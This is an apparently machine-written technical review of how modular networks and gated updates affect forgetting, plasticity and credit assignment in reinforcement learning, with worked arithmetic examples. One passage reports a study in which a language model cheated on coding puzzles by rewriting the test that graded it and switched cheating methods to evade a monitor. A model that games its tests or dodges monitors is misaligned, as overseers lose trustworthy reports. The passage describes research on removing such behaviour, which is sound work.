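# Modular networks that confine learning to the parts in use, and their effect on forgetting and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

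## Forgetting, credit assignment and the case for modules

A modular neural network consists of modules, each with its own parameters, and an agent can use only some of the modules for a given input or task. A monolithic network uses all its parameters for every task. Training a modular network on one task can leave the modules that task doesn't use unchanged. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have claimed that this helps the agent keep old skills while it learns new ones, and makes it easier to work out which part of the agent earned a reward or caused a failure.

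### An agent that learns by reward

A robot first learns to open a door and then to lift a box. At each step it observes a state (a camera image and its joint positions), takes an action and receives a reward, say 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If the robot turns the handle (reward 0) and then pushes (reward 1), and γ is 0.9, the return from the moment of turning is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value function gives the expected return from each state if the robot follows its policy.

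The robot has to estimate these values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does so by comparing successive estimates. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimate for the state the robot has just left, r is the reward it received and V(s′) is the estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 with a hand on the handle and 0.7 with the handle turned. Turning the handle brings no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23. The robot's position is better than it had estimated, and it raises the earlier estimate by a fraction of 0.23.

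Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, for which Graham (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update

θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(a|s) G

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, α for the step size, π(a|s) for the probability of the chosen action and G for the return. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the action's log-probability rises with that parameter. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the direction of its entry, and the return scales the move, so actions that precede high returns become more likely. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate values, and use its estimate in place of the return to make the updates less noisy. In a monolithic network, most entries of the gradient are usually nonzero, so a step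 that improves how the agent lifts the box also changes most of the weights that open the door.

### Forgetting, interference and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that helped make the problem known. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 sums that involve adding two. Correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten and to zero by 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the old list gradually. French traces the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows it to generalise.

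A score of zero on old material can overstate how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and often found that one that seemed to have lost everything recovered it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

Interference is the change that an update for one input or task causes in the network's output on another. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) measures it as the effect of a gradient step for one sample on the loss at another. Forgetting is a fall in performance over a stretch of training, whereas interference occurs at every update and can help or harm. For example, a robot has generalised if learning to grip a door handle also improves its grip on a box. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022),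 interference is a problem when an update to the value of one state influences the output at other states too much.

Graham tested whether the similarity of two tasks predicts how much an agent forgets, using agents that find short routes through graphs. Forgetting varied widely, but similarity by itself had no statistically significant effect. Instead of a neural network, the agents used a table with a separate entry for each state and action. This prevents interference between entries, but a new task can still overwrite an entry that the old task needs, so separate storage protects a skill only if different tasks use different parts of the storage.

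An agent can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new, without forgetting anything. *AltNet* (2025) counts plasticity as lost when further training improves a network less effectively than it would a freshly initialised one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that standard methods gradually decline in both image classification and reinforcement learning until they learn no better than a shallow network. The decline can occur even on a single task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied it in agents on single control tasks and found it most pronounced early in training. Its cause is disputed. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) points to internal representations that collapse into a few dimensions, while *AltNet* treats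 the precise cause as unknown. Good retention is little evidence that an agent can still learn, since a robot whose weights are all frozen would keep the door skill perfectly but never learn to lift the box.

### Two kinds of credit assignment

Suppose the robot drops the box after forty steps. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of finding which earlier action led to the drop, perhaps the loose grip at step 12 or the fast swing at step 35. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions. Structural credit assignment is the problem of finding which parameters or modules should change in response, perhaps those that estimate the weight of the box or those that close the fingers. *Time-Scaling Is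 What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives temporal-difference learning as the standard method for the temporal problem and backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight in a network, as the standard for the structural one.

The structural problem is easiest to see in networks trained without backpropagation. *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2023) considers networks in which every unit is a small reinforcement learner and all units receive the same reward. Learning is slow and gets worse as the network grows, because the units explore independently and the shared reward doesn't separate their contributions. Backpropagation removes much of this difficulty by computing how each weight affected the probability of the action, but it cannot establish whether the action deserved credit for the reward. If the robot gripped the box badly and succeeded by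 luck, backpropagation still strengthens the weights that produced the bad grip.

Modules could help directly with structural credit, because a module that took no part in an action receives no update for it. They help with temporal credit only indirectly, for instance if different modules act at different times, so that knowing which module was active narrows down when the mistake happened. If all modules act at every step, the robot still has to find out which of its forty actions mattered.

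### Why reinforcement learning makes both problems harder

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives three reasons why interference should be worse in reinforcement learning, even on a single task. First, successive observations are similar, so the robot may train for a long time only on views of the door handle. Second, the data change as the robot's policy changes. Once it opens the door reliably, it rarely sees the failures it learned from. Third, the training targets change as the network learns, because the temporal-difference error includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. The paper presents these reasons as conventional wisdom that is difficult to verify in complex settings because there is no established measure of interference during learning.

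*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that late rewards add to the trouble. They also link forgetting to credit assignment, because the robot then relies on its value estimates to pass credit back to earlier actions, and interference can distort those estimates. An update made for the box may shift the estimate for "handle turned" from 0.7 to 0.3. The error for turning the handle then falls from 0.23 to 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.13, and the robot learns to avoid a correct action.

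### How to measure retention and transfer

In continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward on tasks that arrive one after another, usually without returning to earlier ones, whereas in multi-task reinforcement learning it trains on several tasks during the same period. The usual measures for continual learning start from a table of scores between 0 and 1, obtained by testing the agent on every task after each stage of training. The scores below are invented.

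| Stage of training | Score on the door | Score on the box |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the door | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After further training on the box | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Pan and colleagues define the measures as follows.

- **Final average performance** is the mean of the last row: (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70.
- **Forgetting** is the score on a task at the end of its own training minus the final score, with negative results set to zero. For the door it is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. With more tasks one averages over all but the last.
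- **Backward transfer**, the effect of later training on earlier tasks, is the same difference with the sign reversed and no floor: 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. Had practice with the box raised the door score to 0.95, backward transfer would be +0.05 and forgetting 0.
- **Forward transfer**, the effect of earlier tasks on learning later ones, needs the whole learning curve. Suppose the robot's score on the box averages 0.55 over the period of training on it, and a new robot that never saw the door averages 0.40 over a period of the same length. Forward transfer is the gain as a share of the possible gain: (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25.

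Benchmarks define forgetting and transfer differently. Some measure forgetting from the best score the agent ever reached, and some define transfer as the score on a task before any training on it, which is 0.10 for the box. No single number is enough to judge an agent. An agent that never learned to open the door has a forgetting score of zero, and so does one that stores a separate network for every task, which uses more memory with each new task. Pan and colleagues therefore count scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources, alongside retention and plasticity.

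### The two claims as hypotheses

Mendez and Eaton (2022) argue in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* that if an agent updates only the components a new task uses, it cannot forget what the unused components hold. This is true by construction for the parameters of an unused module. Whether the agent keeps its skills has to be tested, because old and new tasks may share modules and the mechanism that selects modules may change.

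Under the retention claim, a modular agent should forget less than a monolithic agent of equal size when both are trained on the same sequence of tasks for the same number of steps. Its final average performance should also be at least as good. To attribute the difference to the modules, a researcher must also hold constant other aids to retention, such as frozen weights, replay (training again on stored experience from earlier tasks) and task labels (signals that identify the current task).

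If confining updates improves credit assignment, an agent with confined updates should reach a given return in fewer steps from the same reward signal, because the reward changes only the parts responsible. Faster learning alone is weak evidence of better credit assignment, since a modular agent may also learn faster because its tasks interfere less. A sharper test would be to change one part of the problem, such as a robot's gripper, and check whether learning occurs mainly in the gripping module.

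The claim about credit assignment is harder to support, as an example from Mendez and Eaton shows. They divide robot manipulation into subproblems for the arm, the object, the obstacle and the objective, all of which the robot must solve at every time step. Every module is therefore in use whenever a reward arrives, so restricting learning to the modules in use does not separate their contributions.

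### From mixtures of experts to deep networks

Confining updates to reduce interference is an old idea. In 1990 Kortge argued that an error should change only the active units responsible for it, because changing any others disturbs the network's output on other patterns. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) built a similar principle into the network's structure. It combined several small "expert" networks with a gating network, or router, that selects which experts handle each case. When the output is wrong, only the selected experts and the router change.

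To make this work, Jacobs and colleagues assigned credit by comparing each expert's own output with the correct answer. Earlier designs compared the blended output of all experts with the correct answer, so each expert had to cancel whatever error the others left, and a change in one altered the error signal of all the rest. With separate comparisons, a change in one expert could still shift how much responsibility the router gave another, but it could not reverse the direction in which the other's output had to move.

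They tested the design on four vowel classes spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data, while two monolithic networks needed 2,209 and 2,435. All reached 90% accuracy on new speakers. The result supports faster learning under interference. The learning was supervised, meaning every example came with its correct answer, and all the examples were present throughout, so the experiment did not test retention. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) tested ten vowels and reported an error on new speakers of 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for a single network. In one of its comparisons, however, the mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters and the single network with slightly more than 1,200.

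In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan applied the method to a simulated robot arm that carried different payloads. Six experts learned the task faster than a single network, and different experts came to control the arm with light, medium and heavy loads. The router received the identity of the payload, which amounts to a task label. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1991), Jordan and Jacobs extended the design to nested groups of experts.

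Modules alone did not prevent forgetting in a test with tasks in sequence. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov, 1995) modelled people who learn to move a handle against one force field and then against its opposite. The model was a mixture of four experts, one of which learned ten times faster than the others. That expert adapted to both force fields, and the second overwrote the first. The model retained what it had learned only after the researchers added an offline phase, in which the fast expert's outputs trained the slower ones. Until then, nothing had directed the two tasks to different experts.

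Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune later used simulated evolution and found that more modular networks learned more and forgot less, according to PsyPost's *Modular brains help organisms learn new skills without forgetting old skills*. In deep networks, a module is often a layer or part of one. In *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each module a component that scores how well an input matches the module's past training data, and added a new module whenever an input matched none of the existing ones. On a sequence of six image classification tasks, their network reached an average accuracy of 67.2% and lost 0.5 percentage points to forgetting, while a single network that continued training reached 47.5% and lost 14.9. But their method also freezes existing modules once the task changes, so the comparison cannot separate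 the effect of modules from that of freezing. A rival modular method depended on task labels, scoring 66.3% on the same sequence when it received them at test time and 41.9% when it did not.

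## How gating keeps a gradient out of a module, and where updates leak

If the router gives a module a weight of exactly zero for an input, backpropagation produces a zero gradient for the module's parameters, so a plain gradient step leaves them unchanged without anyone freezing them. Some optimisers, however, move parameters whose gradient is zero. Even if the module stays unchanged, the agent's output on an old task can change, because it also depends on shared layers, the router and the inputs that reach the module.

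### The gradient of a gated module

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of its modules:

y(x) = Σ_m g_m(x) f_m(x; θ_m)

Here f_m is the output of module m, θ_m is the module's parameters, and g_m(x) is its gate, the weight that the router gives it for input x. Soft gating usually computes the gates with a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so no gate is exactly zero. *SPHERE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes top-K gating, a common form of hard gating. The router scores every expert, applies the softmax to only the K highest scores, and gives all other experts a gate of zero. The paper's simulated robots used two of ten experts for each input.

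If L is the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for module m:

∂L/∂θ_m = (∂L/∂y) · g_m(x) · ∂f_m/∂θ_m

A gate of 0.1 shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its ungated size, and a gate of zero removes it. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2022, derives the same form for a network that selects one expert per input. In that network, an expert's gradient contains the gate and an indicator that equals 1 if the router chose the expert and 0 otherwise.

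In reinforcement learning, the return or the temporal-difference error enters the gradient through the first factor, ∂L/∂y. A large reward therefore makes the update larger, but a module whose gate is closed still receives no gradient. The claim about structural credit assignment is based on this, and it also depends on the router selecting the right module. If the router selects the robot's lifting module while the robot stands at the door, the lifting module receives the update for opening the door.

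### How training on a new input changes an old output

A gradient step of size η on a new input changes the parameters by −η (∂L/∂y) ∇y(x_new), where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to all the network's parameters. To first order, the output on an old input then changes by

Δy(x_old) ≈ −η (∂L/∂y) ∇y(x_old) · ∇y(x_new)

with ∂L/∂y taken at the new input. The dot is an inner product: one multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A parameter contributes only if it affects both outputs. Luo and colleagues collect these inner products for all pairs of inputs in a matrix K, and write the change in all outputs at once as −ηK times the gradient of the loss.

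In the gated network, with the router held fixed, the inner product splits into one term per module:

∇y(x_old) · ∇y(x_new) = Σ_m g_m(x_old) g_m(x_new) ∇f_m(x_old) · ∇f_m(x_new)

Each term contains the module's gates for both inputs, so the term is zero if either gate is zero. If no module is active for both inputs, the whole sum is zero. The old output then stays the same after any number of steps, because none of the parameters it depends on have changed. For the same reason, practice with the box cannot improve the robot's grip on the door handle if the two skills share no parameters.

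### A worked example

Suppose a network outputs a single weight w on every task. It has learned an old task with a target of 1, so w = 1. The new task has a target of −1. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is the output minus the target, which is 2 at first. Training stops when w = −1, and the network then outputs −1 on the old task too.

Now suppose two modules have one weight each, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, with soft gates of 0.9 and 0.1 on the old task and 0.1 and 0.9 on the new one. The output on the old task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. The output on the new task is 0.1 and its target is −1, so the error is 1.1 and the gradients are 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11 for w₁ and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for w₂. The gradients keep this ratio of one to nine throughout training, so the weights follow w₁ = 1 − 0.1c and w₂ = −0.9c, where c grows from zero. The new output is 0.1 − 0.82c, which reaches −1 when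 c is about 1.34. The weights end near 0.87 and −1.21, and the old output has fallen from 0.90 to 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × (−1.21) = 0.66.

The two weights contribute equally to the fall of 0.24. w₁ moved by only 0.13 but has a gate of 0.9 on the old task, while w₂ moved by 1.21 and has a gate of 0.1 there. Freezing w₁ would therefore solve only part of the problem, because w₂ would have to go to −1.22 to fit the new task, and the old output would still fall to 0.78.

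With hard gates, the old task uses only w₁ and the new task uses only w₂. Training on the new task moves w₂ to −1 and leaves the old task's output at 1.

| Arrangement | Weights after the new task | Old output before | Old output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weight | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two modules, soft gates | 0.87 and −1.21 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Two modules, soft gates, w₁ frozen | 1 and −1.22 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
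| Two modules, hard gates | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 |

Sharper soft gates reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. With gates of 0.99 and 0.01, learning one new task lowers the old task's output by 0.02, and further tasks may lower it more.

### Shared layers and the router

Most modular networks have some parameters that every task uses, such as an encoder that processes camera images for the modules or an output head that turns their results into actions. Suppose the two-module network with hard gates also has a shared output head that multiplies the active module's weight by c, which starts at 1. On the new task the output is c × w₂, and gradient descent changes both factors. With small steps, c ends at 1.27 and w₂ at −0.79, so their product is the required −1. The old task's output, c × w₁, rises from 1 to 1.27 although w₁ hasn't changed. The arithmetic is the same if c is an encoder in front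 of the modules.

One remedy is to give each task its own output layer. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2022 image-classification paper, keeps a shared output layer but blocks the gradients of outputs for classes that are absent from the current task. Other designs deliberately share parameters. For example, one of the networks that Luo and colleagues tested includes experts that are active for every input, so gating doesn't shield them from updates.

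The router's own parameters can change even when a module's gate is zero. Under soft gating, a change in the router also shifts the blend of modules for old inputs. Under hard gating, a small change usually has no effect, but it can have a large one if two scores are close. Suppose the router gives the old input a score of 1.01 for the first module and 1.00 for the second. If an update for the new task raises the second score by 0.02, the router sends the old input to the second module, and in the worked example the output jumps from 1 to −1. The weight w₁ still holds the old skill, but the network no longer uses it. The first-order formula doesn't capture this jump, because the gates are constant on either side of the switch.

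Luo and colleagues treat the router's contribution as fixed in their analysis of plasticity because the router has far fewer parameters than the experts. Parameter count is a poor guide to forgetting, however, because even a small router can misdirect every input. Choosing the module by task label removes this leak, but how much learned routers forget has to be measured in experiments.

### Optimisers that move idle modules

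Many optimisers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, in place of the current gradient. A typical rule adds 0.9 of the old average to 0.1 of the new gradient. When a module becomes idle, its gradient is zero, but the average shrinks by only a tenth per step, so the module's weights keep changing. These later updates add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …, or nine times the step that the average would have produced when the task switched. This drift follows the old task's last gradients, so it may do little harm. But when both tasks use a module, momentum mixes the previous task's gradient into the current update, which can cause interference, as *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* points out.

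Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can do more damage to a module that stays idle for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.9999. After 10,000 idle steps, a weight of 1 shrinks to 0.37, and so does the old output in the example with hard gates. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) notes that both momentum and weight decay can update parameters whose current gradient is zero.

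Whether this happens can depend on how the program handles idle modules. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, its optimisers take a step if a parameter's gradient is zero but skip the parameter if it has no gradient. A program that runs every module and multiplies some of the outputs by zero produces zero gradients, so the idle modules still drift and decay. If the program doesn't run the idle modules, they get no gradients and the optimiser skips them, provided that the program has removed earlier gradients rather than setting them to zero. *ExpertMuon-Compass*, an optimiser for mixtures of experts published in 2026, has an explicit rule that an expert receiving no input in a step keeps both its weights and its momentum.

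Adam, another common optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that this would cancel the overall scaling that their masks apply to a module's gradients. Soft gates have the same problem. In the worked example, the gradient of w₁ is always a ninth of that of w₂, and Adam removes this difference if it starts afresh on the new task. Both weights then fall by 1.1, to −0.1 and −1.1, and the old output drops from 0.90 to −0.20 rather than to 0.66. Ward and colleagues avoid the cancellation by computing the estimate from the unmasked gradients. *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (2026) also corrects for the difference between masking a gradient and masking the optimiser's update.

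### Changed inputs and changed targets

Modules often form a chain, in which each module's output is the next one's input. Suppose the robot has a vision module that locates objects and another module that grips door handles. Training on the box changes the vision module, and its estimate of the handle's position shifts by two centimetres. The gripping module's parameters have not changed, but it now closes the fingers in the wrong place. In the interference formula for the whole network, this effect appears in the vision module's term, which is nonzero because both tasks use that module.

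Modules that act one after another can disturb each other even without sharing parameters. If the module that moves the hand towards the handle learns to stop a little earlier, the module that turns the handle starts from positions that weren't in its training. The inner product doesn't capture this effect because it compares outputs on fixed inputs, and here the robot reaches different states.

Temporal-difference learning also connects modules through their targets. Suppose one module estimates the value of having a hand on the handle and another estimates the value of having turned it. Updating the first estimate changes only the first module, because the method treats the target, r + γV(s′), as a fixed number. But V(s′) comes from the second module. If training on the box lowers that estimate, as in the earlier example, the first module's target falls too. The first module doesn't change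 while it is idle, but once the robot practises on the door again, every update pulls it towards the wrong value, even though its gate is working correctly. An actor-critic agent has the same weakness if one critic supplies the errors for several policy modules.

### Gating the computation or only the learning

A gate in the forward computation removes a module from the output, which also blocks its gradient. Blocking only the gradient, for example by setting it to zero before the optimiser uses it, leaves the output unchanged but gives weaker protection. Suppose a network has two modules without gates, so that y = w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and all updates to w₁ are blocked during the new task. Training moves w₂ to −2, which makes the output on the new task −1. The output on the old task also changes from 1 to −1, so the network loses the old skill even though w₁ has not changed.

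Hard Attention to the Task (HAT), a method for supervised tasks, uses both kinds of gate. As *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) describes it, HAT learns a mask for each task that multiplies the output of every neuron by a value close to 0 or 1, except in the last layer, which is separate for each task. *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for its gradients. HAT blocks the gradient of a connection if earlier tasks use the neurons at both of its ends. A connection with an unused neuron at one end can change freely without disturbing the old output, but only because the forward mask switches that neuron off whenever the network returns to an old task.

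HAT gradually runs out of parameters that can still change. AdaHAT, by Wang and colleagues, therefore replaces the complete block on updates with a factor of r/(n + r), where n reflects how many earlier tasks use the connection and r grows as free capacity runs out. Deliberately letting some updates through caused slight forgetting but gave better average performance than HAT, especially on long sequences of tasks.

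### An evolved network that gates its own learning

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested gates on learning in a reward-based task that changes over time. A simulated organism meets four food items every day, two nutritious and two poisonous, and learns from reward and punishment which ones to eat. After five days, summer changes to winter, which has its own four items. The seasons alternate for three years. An organism that still remembers the summer items when summer returns can avoid the poisonous ones without trying them again. Eating all the nutritious items and nothing else scores 1, while eating everything or nothing scores 0.5.

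The organism's network has eight inputs for the food items, two for reward and punishment, and one output that determines whether it eats. The connection from neuron j to neuron i changes according to

Δw_ij = η m_i a_i a_j

where a_i and a_j are the activities of the two neurons, η is a learning rate of 0.04, and m_i is a signal from special "modulatory" neurons. When m_i is zero, the connections into neuron i stay fixed but the neuron still contributes to the output. The signal therefore gates only the learning.

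The networks evolved in simulation over 20,000 generations, with 100 runs for each of two conditions. Selection favoured performance alone in one condition, and both performance and fewer connections in the other. Earlier work had shown that favouring fewer connections produces modular networks. The networks selected for fewer connections reached a median score of 0.94, against 0.78 for the others. In a separate test, Ellefsen and colleagues trained the best networks on winter items for 50 days and then on summer items for 20. The networks selected for fewer connections kept more of what they had learned about winter and also learned the summer items better.

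To check that retention explained the advantage, the researchers repeated the evolution but reset the learned connections to random values after every season. Both groups then scored 0.91. The resets slightly lowered the connection-cost networks' score but raised the other networks' score from 0.78, probably because old learning had been interfering with new learning. In another control, the researchers removed the modulatory neurons and fixed m_i at 1. The scores fell to 0.72 and 0.70, and neither group learned enough to compare forgetting.

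These results are good evidence that the connection cost improved retention, but weaker evidence that modules did, because the two groups differed more in the number of connections (a median of 35.5 against 82) than in their modularity scores (0.25 against 0.20). Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse connections alone may have reduced forgetting. The advantage also shrank when they made the seasons longer. The clearest modules did not correspond to tasks. In 31% of the runs with a connection cost, and 4% of those without, the reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs. Networks with this division scored 0.87, and those without it 0.80. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a separate place for reward signals helps learning. According to a follow-up study, *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple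 neural networks*, separate modules for different tasks did not emerge in the original experiment.

### Masks chosen by data label

In Ellefsen's networks, evolution determined when each connection could learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the researcher choose instead, with masks that depend on a label attached to the data. The forward computation stays the same. During backpropagation, the method multiplies the gradient along each connection of the computation by a factor α that can differ from one example to the next. A factor of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. In code, for an activation "act" and a mask of zeros and ones, the method replaces the activation with

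mask × act + (1 − mask) × detach(act)

where "detach" keeps the value of the activation but stops its gradient. The sum always equals the original activation, so the mask has no effect on the output.

Cloud and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment used a 5 × 5 grid in which two squares end the episode. The agent should go to the square called Diamond and avoid the one called Ghost, but most episodes have no label showing which one it reached. The policy network has a router and two experts, one intended for each square. When a label is available, Cloud and colleagues update only the expert for the square that the agent reached and train the router to select that expert. Episodes without a label produce an ordinary REINFORCE update. After training, they use only the Diamond expert. With labels for 5% of arrivals at the two squares, it performed about as well as the comparison methods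 did with six times as many. One comparison method penalised Ghost only when a label was available, and its agent learned to avoid Ghost in those cases and seek it out otherwise.

The experiment shows that a researcher can direct credit for a reward to a chosen module and then use that module by itself. Because the label identifies which module deserves the credit, the experiment doesn't show whether a modular agent could work this out. It also didn't test retention, since both squares were present throughout training.

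Cloud and colleagues also found a benefit of leaving the forward computation ungated. They trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to confine everything about forests to neurons that they could later delete. This worked even when they labelled only some of the forest stories. They suggest that the chosen neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and, because these neurons also help predict the unlabelled ones, leave the rest of the network less to learn. They call this absorption. In a design with hard gates, the expert for forests handled only labelled stories, so the other expert learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Deleting the forest expert then removed the knowledge only when every story had a label.

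Masks on activations also leak within a layer. Suppose a layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes y = W₂h. Blocking the gradient at h stops the update to W₁, because that update passes through h. W₂ still updates, because its gradient is the error at y times the value of h. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore compute all gradients normally and then set those of the protected parameters to zero. When they compared variants of this method for removing knowledge of biology from a language model, masking all the protected parameters gave the best balance between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest. Leaving the attention layers or the second matrix of each layer unmasked made the balance worse.

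They also measured how much an unlabelled example leaks into the protected parameters. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on English and Spanish, aiming to confine Spanish to a small set of neurons, which they then deleted. The training data included 144 million words and word fragments of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 words and fragments, a leak of less than 1%. The leak was larger in smaller models. These models were trained from scratch with supervised learning, and masks are less effective in a model that already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule inside a pretrained mixture of experts and then removed the experts meant for hazardous knowledge. The remaining model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge, because masks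 prevent new learning in the original experts but don't remove what those experts already contain.

Ward and colleagues brought the method back to reinforcement learning, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They froze the original model and added two modules, called "retain" and "forget". A monitor flagged some of the attempts in which the model cheated. Flagged attempts updated only the forget module, with a doubled gradient, and all others updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the forget module.

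In their main experiment, the model solved arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by rewriting the test that graded it. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model switched to another and cheated in about 26% of attempts. With their method, GRAFT, cheating fell almost to zero after they deleted one of the two modules, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they instead updated both modules on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. This comparison isolates the effect of the masks, since both versions have the same modules and the same frozen original model.

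Ward and colleagues also had to remove a coupling through the reward. Their training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same puzzle. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts differ from it by 0.25 and −0.75. The flagged attempts therefore change the retain module's update, even though their own gradients never reach it. The researchers leave flagged attempts out of the average, which changes the differences to 0.5 and −0.5. They still divide these differences by the standard deviation of the whole group, so a weaker coupling remains.

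Because both modules contribute to the output during this training, each can come to depend on the other. For example, two weights that learn together to produce an output of 1 may settle at 0.5 each, and deleting one leaves an output of 0.5. GRAFT therefore also trains the retain module alone, usually on a separate task that offers no way to cheat. Skipping this step made little difference in the arithmetic experiment, but performance fell almost to zero in two of six simpler environments. The method has other weaknesses. Deleting the forget module can remove useful skills, because unflagged attempts update both modules. If the model comes to cheat in every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for the reward to reinforce.

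## A separate module for each task

The strictest way to confine learning is to give every task its own parameters and freeze them when training on the task ends. The agent uses a task label to select the parameters instead of a learned router, which could send an old task to the wrong module.

Hard gating alone would not protect old skills in most of these designs, because new tasks reuse old modules. Suppose the robot's module for lifting a box takes features from its module for opening a door. The door module is then active while the robot learns to lift the box, and backpropagation would send it a gradient. Freezing the door module blocks this gradient but still lets the box module use the door module's output.

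### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train a network on the first task and then freeze it. For the second task they add another network, or column, with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the previous layer in its own column and, through lateral connections, in every older column. The output of layer i in column k is

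h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_(i−1)^(k) + Σ_(j<k) U_i^(k:j) h_(i−1)^(j) )

where W stands for the column's own weights, U for the lateral weights from an older column j, and f is a function that sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the newest column's W and U. No connection leads from a new column to an old one, so the old policies stay exactly as they were.

The agent stores every column. Because each new column connects to all the older ones, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. Twenty tasks need 20 columns and connections between 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of columns. Rusu and colleagues added small "adapter" layers that compress the old features, and found that the agent relied on a smaller share of these features as the number of columns grew. They concluded that pruning might limit the growth in parameters.

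Since the design rules out forgetting, the experiments measured transfer, comparing the area under the learning curve on a new game with that of a single column trained only on that game. On variants of the video game Pong, two-column networks averaged 209% of this baseline, and fine-tuning, which continues to train the old network on the new game, averaged 181%. On 12 other Atari games, two columns averaged 132%, four columns 141%, and fine-tuning 133%. In 3D mazes, two columns averaged 491% and fine-tuning 235%, but the medians were 115% and 112%, so a few large gains account for most of the difference.

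A control with a frozen first column of random weights averaged 134% on Pong, 96% on the Atari games and 185% in the mazes. Extra size therefore explains some of the gain on Pong and in the mazes, but learned features did better than random ones in all three sets of tasks. Each result averages the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so typical runs may have done worse. Transfer on the Atari games was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own.

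### PathNet

A progressive network grows with every task. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) instead trains paths through a fixed-size pool of modules. Its network for Atari games had four layers of ten modules, and a path could use up to four modules in each layer. Each layer adds up the outputs of its active modules and passes the sum on. Each task has its own output layer.

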